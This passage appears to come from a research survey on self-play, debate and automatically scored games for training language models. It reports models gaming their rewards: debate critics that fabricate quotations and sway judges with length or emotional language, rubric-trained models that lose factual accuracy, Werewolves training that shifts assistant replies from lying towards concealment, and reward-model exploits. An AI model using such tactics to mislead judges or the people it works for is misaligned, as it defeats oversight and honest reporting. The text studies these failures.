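### Critics that mislead the judge

The debate results depended on limiting Bob's critique to 50, 100 or 150 words. Without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. A word limit is a crude way to do this, since it can also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

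Even within the limit, Bob's critiques were not what the researchers had hoped for. Bob was usually prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. Later that became rare, because Bob got a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer, right or wrong. Some critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem or demanded in capital letters that the judge reject the answer. With the weaker judge, Bob regularly made up quotations. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this, since they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who must argue the case whatever the facts.

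Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a model to propose and criticise mathematical solutions. That model's solutions also became more accurate, and with a weak judge, debate did better than training on the judge's verdict alone. But the judge's verdicts got worse during training. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In debates with a second round, the critic would first agree with the solution and then denounce it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

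The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Kenton and colleagues stress that the model Wells and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve most of its problems, and that the judge could already assess most solutions. The critic therefore had few real errors to find and could gain more from attacking correct answers. Wells and colleagues also used a much weaker judge in their main comparison, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although the same trend appeared more slowly with a stronger judge. In the basic version of both experiments, the critic spoke last and gained from every rejection. DeepMind's runs without a limit on critiques failed in a similar way, which suggests that the limit explains at least part of the difference.

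Accuracy rose while the judge got worse, which is possible when the judge errs towards rejection. Suppose a critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. A right answer still earns 0.15 more reward on average, so training still favours it. If Alice has instead persuaded the judge to accept 95% of answers, right or wrong, a right answer earns nothing extra. Elasky and colleagues similarly argue that accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But if Bob wins whatever Alice writes, she again earns no extra reward for being right.

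Another DeepMind experiment shows how hard it is to train truthful critics. The team froze Alice and trained Bob using the answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that alone, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Bob could evidently learn to recognise errors, so the difficulty was in persuading the judge, perhaps because its votes were noisy or it rarely changed its initial verdict.

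Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling up to 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques of each, then giving more weight to those that won. On programming problems and formal proofs, adding a critic counteracted the judge hacking that appeared when the group selected solutions by the judge's score alone. Also selecting the most effective critiques made no significant difference. At DeepMind, however, preliminary runs with an untrained critic did no better than the judge alone. Arcadia's main experiments used only 28 problems. Its method also treats each problem separately, so it cannot reproduce a trick that spreads from one problem to the next, as Alice's impersonation of the judge did.

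### Human judges and other subjects

The judge in DeepMind's experiment was a language model, and people may respond differently to the same arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. They arranged for about half of these judges to start with a false belief. In the main test, reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

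These results are encouraging for human judges, but they were still wrong 42% of the time after the debate, and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such exploitation by writing debates about detective stories in which one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or a misleading first impression. Across 369 participants, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The true effect could plausibly be as low as 3 points or as high as 14. The researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, but reinforcement learning would search for persuasive devices much more thoroughly than the researchers did.

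Because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect models to judge the debates, while people design the rules and audit the results.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for debate, because a critic can point to a wrong step and the judge can recalculate it. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when a question has no objective answer. Success would also be harder to measure. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest evaluating such training with a more powerful LLM judge that is not used in the training, but that judge could share some of the training judge's biases.

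## Building automatic winners for language tasks

Researchers can sometimes avoid a judge's mistakes by changing the task so that a program determines the winner. They have tried this with generated games, hidden-role games, problems a model writes for itself, and contests over planted information. How useful the program's verdict is depends on who wrote the rule, whether a player can influence it, and whether winning requires the quality developers want.

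### Generated games

SPIRAL's three hand-written games soon stopped producing gains. *GameSmith*, a system from October 2026, uses language models to write more games. One model, the designer, writes the rules in plain language. Another, the engineer, turns them into code by filling the gaps in one of three templates based on SPIRAL's games. The engineer's code determines which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won. The rest of the template is fixed. It controls what each player can see and converts the result into +1, 0 or −1, so the engineer cannot accidentally write a game that rewards both sides.

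Code that runs without errors may still implement the wrong game if the engineer misread the designer's rules. A model from a different family writes a second version from the same rules without seeing the first. The system plays both versions from the same random starting points, with the same program choosing the moves, and rejects the game if the results ever differ. Similar replays test variants of each game. A variant that changes only how the text displays the board must leave every result the same, and a variant with a new rule must change at least one result. The process produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three gave 336 variants. An error could survive if both models misread a rule in the same way, but no player can alter the rule during training.

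A large model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Base was trained to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then trained further through self-play. The table gives its average score on 13 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 45.5 |
| Imitation of moves in the generated games, without the reasoning | 28.8 |
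| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitation on the generated games | 62.5 |
| Imitation on the generated games, then self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation accounts for 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained. Ordinary reasoning problems produced nearly as large a gain with the same teacher and the same amount of text, so most of the improvement probably came from the teacher's written reasoning and not from anything special about games. On Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, ordinary problems beat the games by 5.8 points. The games have the practical advantage of needing no answer key, whereas the researchers kept only solutions to ordinary problems that matched a known answer.

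The self-play gain depended on a new baseline. SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and role, which works poorly when training visits each of several hundred variants only a few times. GameSmith instead uses

b = (K × y + κ × m) / (K + κ),

where y is the average result of the K other plays of the same game and role in the current batch, m is a prediction based on earlier results across all the games, and κ is the weight of that prediction. If K and κ are both 4, an average of +0.5 and a prediction of +0.1 give a baseline of +0.3. With this baseline and an adjustment for the current position, self-play added 2.4 points. With SPIRAL's baseline it added 0.2. On three other models, the new method added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

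These games are useful only if what a model learns from them carries over to other tasks. A wider variety of games seems to help. With the number of recorded games held constant, the average score after imitation rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23.

### Free conversation under fixed rules

Board games and betting games leave little room for conversation. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) used games in which players talk freely but the rules still determine who wins. In Werewolves, two werewolves who know each other's identity play against four villagers. Each night the werewolves remove a player, and each day the survivors talk and then vote someone out. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they are at least as numerous as the remaining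 villagers. A program can determine the winner from the roles and the list of survivors, without interpreting the discussion.

Qwen3-4B was first trained to imitate winning turns by stronger models, then trained on wins and losses in three games of this kind. In the second stage, it played one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and the larger Gemma-3-27B played the opposing team.

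| Qwen3-4B's win rate against Gemma-3-27B | Three trained games | Three new games |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 39% |
| After imitation | 57% | 40% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81% | 54% |

The 54% figure is favourable because He and colleagues selected the version of the model that did best on the new games. After another 60 updates, its win rate on those games fell to 45%, although it kept rising on the training games. A repeat of the whole run scored 38% on the new games after the same number of updates. Ten runs with a lighter training recipe averaged 46%, and all of them beat the imitation-trained model, so some of the improvement seems to carry over to new games.

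The opponent never changed, so this was not self-play. He and his colleagues also had one policy control both teams. After 40 updates, that policy won 69% of the time against Gemma in the games used for training, though it had never played Gemma during training. Training collapsed near update 90, and the model's output ran on until it hit the length limit.

A player in Werewolves can influence the votes that decide the game, even though it cannot change the rules. The other players therefore act as a panel of judges, and they can be wrong. Training taught useful cooperation. The share of the majority side's votes that fell on a hidden opponent rose from 63% after imitation to 82%. Training also taught habits few developers would want. Partway through, 52% of speeches were near-copies of earlier ones, up from 19%. Players with hidden roles accused people they knew to be innocent more often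 (34% of speeches, up from 22%), though they stated fewer falsehoods that the game record could disprove.

The preference for safer deception also appeared outside the games. In a test of assistant conversations where the model had a reason to hide bad news, outright falsification fell from 47% to 31% of dialogues after the longest training. Concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful replies did not change significantly. In the games, the hidden side wins by deceiving people, so an exact verdict rewards deception as reliably as cooperation.

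Researchers can learn more from such games by measuring the skills behind a win. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) records how accurately the policy guesses hidden roles and how often other players follow its vote. The trained policy won 72% to 96% of its games on the good side, depending on the opposing model. According to He and colleagues, the study also found that rewards based only on winning and losing do not reliably teach players to deduce each other's roles.

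### Models that write their own problems

Self-play can also pair a model that sets problems with one that solves them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays both roles. As proposer, it might write a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, it has to predict that output. In other tasks, the solver has to work out the input or the program instead. The proposer doesn't choose the answers to its questions, because they follow from the rules of Python.

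The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is

0 if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 − s,

where s is the solver's success rate over several attempts. A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one it gets right in six earns 0.25. The two players are therefore not in a zero-sum game, because the proposer earns nothing by setting an impossible problem.

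This method raised the average mathematics scores of two seven-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points without any human-written training problems. Zhao and colleagues report that the better of their models scored an average of 1.8 points higher across mathematics and code than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of expert-written examples.

Formal mathematics allows even stricter checking, because the compiler for the programming language Lean can check every step of a proof. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a solver on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, while a second model, the conjecturer, wrote easier theorems for practice. They rewarded the conjecturer for solvable but difficult problems, much as in Absolute Zero. During a long training run, it learned to write theorems with long, convoluted conclusions joined by "or".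 More than 80% of its problems had such conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems. Lean still checked the proofs correctly, but proving these theorems did little to help the solver with the original ones.

The remedy was to bring back a judge, a frozen copy of the starting model called the Guide. It scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity, and this score multiplied the conjecturer's reward. Suppose the solver proves each of two theorems in a quarter of its attempts, which gives both a reward of 0.75 before the Guide's score is applied. If the Guide scores them 0.9 and 0.2, the conjecturer earns 0.68 for the first and 0.15 for the second. The team wrote the Guide's prompt after reading many generated problems and noting their faults, so the prompt reflects human taste. The Guide never decides whether a proof is valid, which limits the harm its scores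 can cause.

A curve fitted to the results predicts that the method would eventually solve 67.1% of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That difference is small, and Bailey and colleagues treat gaps below 1.1 points with caution. Showing the conjecturer an unsolved theorem to work towards mattered more, because a version with neither this nor the Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. After 6.3 million attempts, the seven-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a model almost a hundred times larger proved with four tries at each. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had practised on those same theorems throughout.

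A proof can also be valid for the wrong theorem. Software had translated the original problems into Lean, and the team used another language model to filter out translations that were impossible to prove. If a mistranslated statement is still provable, the compiler cannot detect that it differs from what the mathematician meant.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) models one kind of conjecturer as a random walk between theorems. Each step joins two theorems, and each prover under consideration has nearly the same chance of proving one as the other. This describes the hope that many small steps can lead from easy theorems to hard ones, but the checker does not measure whether the walk is leading to useful theorems.

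### When the player writes the reward

SPADE gives the proposer much more control. Liu and colleagues had a single model write whole training environments as Python programs, including the starting situation, the effect of each action and the code that assigns the reward. The same model then trained in them. Because a player writes the rule for winning, it could in principle write one that gives it an easy win.

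The reward for designing an environment removes much of that temptation. The designer also writes a hint that must not reveal the exact answer, and the solver tries the environment with and without it. Part of the designer's reward is

average result with the hint − average result without it.

Forty percent of the designer's reward depends on how much a hint raises the solver's average result. In one environment about audio, the hint raised the average from 0.30 to 0.65, a difference of 0.35. An environment that always rewards the solver scores zero on this measure, as does an impossible one, because the hint makes no difference. The other 60% of the reward favours environments that the solver wins 40% to 60% of the time.

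This selects for problems at the right difficulty but doesn't show that the reward code matches the task description. The system checked that each game's code was valid and ran without errors, which would not detect a wrong scoring rule. If a hint led the solver to a bug in that rule, the environment could even look especially instructive. Tests outside the training environments are therefore better evidence. On eight such tests, a 30-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on a fixed set of hand-built environments. Its score on competition mathematics rose by only about one point.

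The model could not do this unaided. Each new environment started from a document in a large collection of human writing, and the designer was also given earlier environments that had worked well. Without the documents, the average score reached only 53.5, and at one stage the designer produced the same maze 41 times in a row. Without the earlier environments, the average score reached 53.2. When the team also stopped training the designer, the score fell to 40.5, well below the starting level.

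No tool like Python or Lean can check the answers to ordinary instructions. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) kept the two roles but used a learned reward model to score the answers. A challenger tries to write instructions on which the solver will score low, and the solver tries to score high. Training degenerated in some runs. With one reward model, the solver learned to raise its score by answering most requests in Python, whether or not they called for code.

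Kuba and colleagues responded by having the original model rate each exchange on a seven-point checklist covering the clarity of the request and the usefulness of the reply. They added the rating to both players' rewards, so both were rewarded for sensible exchanges and the game was no longer zero-sum. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely without degenerating.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each trained model's answers with those of the original three-billion-parameter model. Compared with itself, the original would win a third of the time and tie another third. Language Self-Play won 40.6% of comparisons, about the same as ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions (40.9%). Applied after that ordinary training, it raised the win rate to 43.1%, while the version without the checklist lowered it to 40.0%. The checklist evidently helped, but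 only model judgements support the claim that the answers improved. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, whether a prediction of a program's output is correct does not depend on a model's judgement.

### Planted markers

Contests between an attacking and a defending model can have an automatic winner if the organisers know exactly what the attacker is trying to obtain. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe an arena in which both sides compete over a third model, the target. The organisers place invented confidential records in the target's data, and the participants can declare in advance which marker would prove success. If that marker appears in what the attacker obtains, a program awards the attacker the round without consulting a language model. Checking for the marker also distinguishes a real disclosure from fabricated text that only looks confidential.

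The players cannot change the marker during a round, but its usefulness depends on whoever chose it, because the arena accepts declared markers without checking them. We may also learn little about the winner from a win. In one run, a minimal defence won all 30 rounds without blocking anything, because the target refused every request by itself. Shen and colleagues therefore separately count the rounds in which the defence changed the outcome, and there were none in that run.

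Markers can detect the disclosure of known information. Deciding whether a reply is harmful in a more open-ended way still requires a judge, and ACEA uses an LLM for this. The arena tests models without training them, but the same kind of verdict could serve as a training reward.

### Tasks that resist a rule

A task is suited to an automatic winner if someone can define success before seeing the answers and a program can check for it. Closed games, formal proofs and calculations meet these conditions, but much everyday language work only partly meets them.

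A program can check the length of a summary or the rhyme scheme of a poem, but a poem can rhyme perfectly and still be dull. Advice is even harder to judge automatically. If someone asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business, a program could check the tax rules in the reply, but the outcome may take years to appear and will depend partly on luck. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the person had chosen differently.

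In a conflict of values, people disagree about what should count as winning. Suppose two siblings disagree about an inheritance. One cared for their parents for years, and the other is much poorer. A program that picks the proposal closest to equal shares would give exact and consistent verdicts, but the siblings disagree about whether equal shares are fair. Whoever wrote the rule has already taken a position on that question, and more accurate scoring would not settle it.

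### Scoring rubrics

A common compromise is a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. A model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and code adds up the points. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

For a medical question, a rubric might give five points for listing warning signs, three for explaining when to see a doctor and two for stating a safe dose. An answer that lists warning signs and states a safe dose, but doesn't explain when to see a doctor, scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as useful where good answers vary too much to match against a reference. Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check, for example by penalising faulty steps in a solution that reaches the right number.

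A rubric score is an exact sum of yes-or-no verdicts, but each verdict is still a judgement. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the judge's verdicts. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward on medical questions kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. Early in training, all three stronger models rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

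The rubrics had a deeper problem that better judging did not solve. When the three strong models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or avoiding faults. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The judges were all models and could share a bias, but the drop in factual correctness is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

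*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the typical ways to exploit a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to one fixed list. This may make the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

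*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check every criterion that code can check and a model to judge the others. The model sees only the material it needs. For a letter to a patient, the program could confirm the length and the appointment date, and the model would judge whether the tone was kind.

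## Whether the opponent or the verdict produces the gain

When a language model moves from preference training to self-play under fixed rules, it gains both an opponent and an exact verdict. Either could explain an improvement, and so could harder practice or another part of the training. In *GameSmith*, for example, most of the gain came from imitating a larger model. DeepMind's debate experiment kept the task fixed and changed how the verdict was reached, and an answer checker with no opponent did better than a judge with a critic. Other researchers have kept the verdict automatic and changed the opponent or the players' goals.

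### A negotiation with three objectives

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) used a game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only what the items are worth to them. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items they claim. If the two claims add up to exactly the items available, a program awards points. Otherwise both players get nothing.

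The researchers could change the players' goals without changing anything else. If a player's own items are worth X and the other player's are worth Y to their owner, the first player's reward is

X + λY.

Suppose a deal is worth 7 points to one player and 5 to the other. When λ is 1, both receive 12 and the game is cooperative. When λ is 0, they receive 7 and 5, so their interests are mixed. When λ is −1, they receive +2 and −2, and the game is zero-sum.

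In each of up to ten rounds, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against a copy of itself, then trained on the dialogues that earned above-average rewards. The researchers also collected 1,175 dialogues between their models and people.

| Objective | Average score with its own copy | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 to 12.1 | 4.6 to 11.6 |
| Mixed | 0.4 to 5.8 | 0.8 to 4.9 |

In the zero-sum version, two copies of the same model playing each other always average a score of zero, so the researchers tested each round's model in 100 games against GPT-4. The model did not improve from round to round. In preliminary games with people, it failed to reach a deal about 95% of the time.

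The model had learned to submit the items that the other player should receive. Suppose two copies agree that the first gets the books and the second gets the hats. The first then claims the hats and the second claims the books. These claims are still compatible, so the program records a deal. But a person in the second copy's place would claim the hats as agreed, so both players would claim the hats and neither would score.

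Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of useful examples. Few zero-sum games ended in a deal, so a handful that succeeded in this odd way could dominate the training data. The failure is therefore better evidence about sparse rewards than about competition in general.

Even where self-play helped, the model learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items but showed little sign of better bargaining. When it played copies of itself, the share of games ending in a deal rose from 6.8% to over 90% in both settings, which accounted for most of the improvement. In the mixed game with people, scores among completed deals did not rise with training. No run trained the model without a partner, so the partner's contribution is unknown, but competition was evidently not necessary for self-play to help.

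### Why the guarantee needs a zero-sum game

Theory would have suggested the opposite pattern. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium that idealised self-play reaches is safe even against strangers.

A cooperative equilibrium does not protect a player whose partner follows a different convention. Two players do well if each claims their own items, or if each claims the other's. Neither pair gains if only one player switches, so both conventions are equilibria, and self-play could settle on either. A player who follows one convention gets nothing when paired with a player who follows the other.

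Even the zero-sum guarantee is of little use in this game. A player who always claims every item can never score below zero, because the claims match only if the opponent claims nothing, which cannot hurt the first player. Both players can do this, so perfect play averages zero, the same as never making a deal. The model could do better than that only against opponents who make mistakes.

It is less clear why the cooperative model worked so well with people. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for private conventions to form. A language model has also learned from many people's writing, so playing its own copy may resemble playing a varied population. They did not test either idea, and in one of their additional runs, a model got worse with people after further self-play. After initial training on GPT-4's games, its score with people in the mixed game rose from 4.2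 to 5.8 over two rounds of self-play, then fell to 3.6 in the third. Its score with its own copy barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6.

### Language drift

The game comes from *Deal or No Deal?* by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017). They trained small neural networks on 5,808 negotiations between people, then used reinforcement learning to improve the networks' scores. When they updated both negotiators, the dialogue diverged from human language, because the reward depended only on the final deal and any code the two networks shared was as useful as English.

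Lewis and colleagues froze one negotiator and trained the other against it, with one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. This kept the language usable but gave the learner a fixed opponent to exploit. The learner averaged 7.1 points to its frozen partner's 4.2, but 4.3 to people's 5.0. The share of games with people that ended in a deal also fell, from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues found that their reward-driven models tended to repeat the same demand, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people.

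Liao and colleagues used no human dialogues in their main runs, yet people could still negotiate with the resulting models. Dialogue length and vocabulary both shrank in the mixed game and grew in the cooperative game. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a related problem in current models, whose long conversations with copies of themselves drift into the same few patterns whatever the topic. This is more a loss of variety than of readability, but a verdict based only on the deal would penalise neither.

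### Legal arguments with and without an adversary

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, tried to remove the opponent while keeping everything else the same. A student model wrote legal arguments, and a program checked its citations. In the competitive version, a frozen copy of the student, refreshed periodically, attacked each argument, and the student earned a survival reward based on both sides' verified citations. The control used comparable computation and the same kind of checks, but had no opponent or survival reward.

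A separate model then compared unlabeled arguments from the two versions. The competitive version won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9. Kim repeated the test with an adversary that was updated to the latest student every round and cited more verified authorities. The result was 32 wins, 32 losses and 2 ties.

These samples are too small to rule out a useful effect. With 57 decisive comparisons, the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 62%. Results from small samples can also be unstable. In an earlier test on 18 cases, the competitive version seemed 29% better at withstanding attacks, but on 29 cases it was very slightly worse, and 28 of those were ties.

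A fault in the survival reward is more damaging. The reward measured the overlap between the student's citations and an answer key, and it counted the adversary's attack only if the attack involved the same authorities. A good opposing lawyer cites different authorities, which favour the opposing side, so the attacks barely changed the score. The reward had become a measure of recall, the share of expected authorities that the student cited.

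If so, the two versions received nearly the same training signal, and a tie would be likely whether or not competition helps. Kim thinks the second test rules out a weak adversary as the explanation. But a stronger adversary would make little difference if its attacks still didn't affect the reward, and the paper describes changing the final evaluation, not correcting the reward.

Kim also cites an earlier coding study, *Compete Then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026), as evidence that the benefit comes from a verifiable environment and not from competition. In that study, several leading models solved programming problems, and a smaller model trained on the same material in two ways. Before training, the smaller model solved four of 68 new competition problems (5.9%). Imitating the verified solutions lowered this to two (2.9%), while reinforcement learning with tests raised it from four to a peak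 of six (8.8%), before it fell to five (7.4%).

The direction of the result fits other evidence that practice with an exact verdict can help where imitation does not. However, the competition in the paper's title refers to a ranking of the larger models. The smaller model never had an opponent, so the study cannot show that adding one would not help.

### A rival, or extra weight on hard cases

*Agon* (Beliaev, 2026) reports a large gain from a rival. Two versions of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, take turns as drafter and challenger. The drafter writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. The challenger reads a summary of each, with the final answer removed, and writes its own solution. An answer checker assesses the solutions from both roles.

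In the cooperative version, the challenger earns 2 points for a correct answer. In the competitive version, a correct answer earns it 2 points if the draft was also correct and 3 if the draft was wrong. Both versions add the same small reward for correct formatting.

| Training on difficult mathematics | Correct on 300 new problems |
|---|---|
| Answer checking, one attempt | 30% |
| Answer checking, then revising its own attempt | 35% |
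| Reading a rival's draft, cooperative reward | 46% |
| Reading a rival's draft, competitive reward | 61% |

The 15-point gap between the last two rows is too large for the choice of test problems to explain. It could still partly reflect luck in training, because each kind was run only once. For both pairs, Beliaev also used the test problems to choose which model should draft and which should answer.

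The bonus rewards the challenger for beating a rival, but it also gives 50% more weight to correct answers written after a bad draft, which are probably the harder cases. Beliaev acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these two effects. A single model trained with extra weight on hard cases might improve just as much.

Some details favour the view that the verdict, rather than the opponent, produces the gain. The drafter has no reason to obstruct the challenger, because it earns nothing for making the challenger fail. Beliaev also tried adding the difference between the two players' results, which looks more like a contest, but accuracy was only 49%. Subtracting the draft's score only serves as a baseline, because the challenger cannot change an existing draft.

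A further run was meant to test competition when the model could not read the draft, but it failed to do so because all eight attempts in a group faced the same hidden draft, and every correct answer earned the same bonus. The training algorithm rescales rewards within each group, which cancelled the bonus. The model scored 32%, about the same as with ordinary answer checking.

### Changing opponents and fixed ones

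The best evidence in favour of an opponent comes from Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Seirênes*. One model plays both an adversary, which writes a misleading hint for a mathematics problem, and a reasoner, which must solve the problem anyway. The adversary's reward is

success rate without the hint − success rate with it.

If the reasoner solves a problem in six of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the adversary earns 0.375. The reasoner practises both with and without hints, and the same answer check applies to both.

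This raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks from 47.8 to 58.0. Two standard methods with the same training budget reached 52.1 and 53.7. The tests contained no hints, so the model had learned more than how to ignore hints. In a separate 40-hour comparison, ordinary training still scored lower even with three times as many attempts per problem.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on fixed sets of misleading hints, written in advance by the original model or by the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Both sets helped, but less than the changing adversary did. The fixed hints also became less effective as training went on. The share of training steps in which the original model's hints cut the success rate by more than five points fell from 8.7% in the first half of training to 3.9% in the second. With the changing adversary, that share rose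 from 18.4% to 20.4%.

This, together with the failure of fixed opponents in Liu and colleagues' SPIRAL experiments, makes a good case that a changing opponent is better for training than a fixed one. It is stronger evidence for using an opponent than Kim's ties are against it, because here the adversary clearly affected the training. But the changing adversary also gave the model harder practice suited to its current weaknesses. *DUEL* (2026), which describes a similar contest on tasks that combine images and text, argues that an adversarial reward makes tasks harder as the solver improves.

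A model can also get such practice from a cooperative teacher. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, one copy of a model writes problems for another and earns a reward only if the student improves on a set of hard problems. The two do not compete, yet the student can get past problems on which it was stuck. A fair test of whether competition produces the gain would compare the adversary with a helpful teacher like this one.

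### A decisive experiment

Competition mathematics would be a suitable task, because a program and a judge can assess the same answers. The experiment would need to vary three things independently:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Opponent | None, a frozen copy, or a current copy |
| Verdict | An exact answer check, or an LLM judge |
| Difficulty | The same problems for every learner, or problems chosen so that every learner succeeds equally often |

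The second difficulty setting is the important control. If the learner with a current opponent solves half its problems, the learner without one should also get problems it solves half the time. If the advantage disappears under this control, it came from the difficulty of the practice. If the opponent helped only when a judge gave the verdict, it would probably help mainly by exposing the judge's mistakes, as in debate. A benefit under both kinds of verdict at equal difficulty would be much better evidence that competition itself produces the gain.

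The frozen opponent's strength also matters. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) offers a way to vary it, using opponents that range from random play to tree search. Every condition should use the same amount of compute, and an exact check should score the final tests even when a judge supplied the training reward.

The table gives 12 conditions. Training each with five random seeds, the minimum Kim recommends for a follow-up, would take 60 runs. Head-to-head tests would also need to be much larger than Kim's, because detecting a true win rate of 55% four times out of five takes about 780 decisive comparisons. A team with less money could start by comparing a current opponent with no opponent, using an exact verdict and equal difficulty. That comparison is missing from all of these studies.
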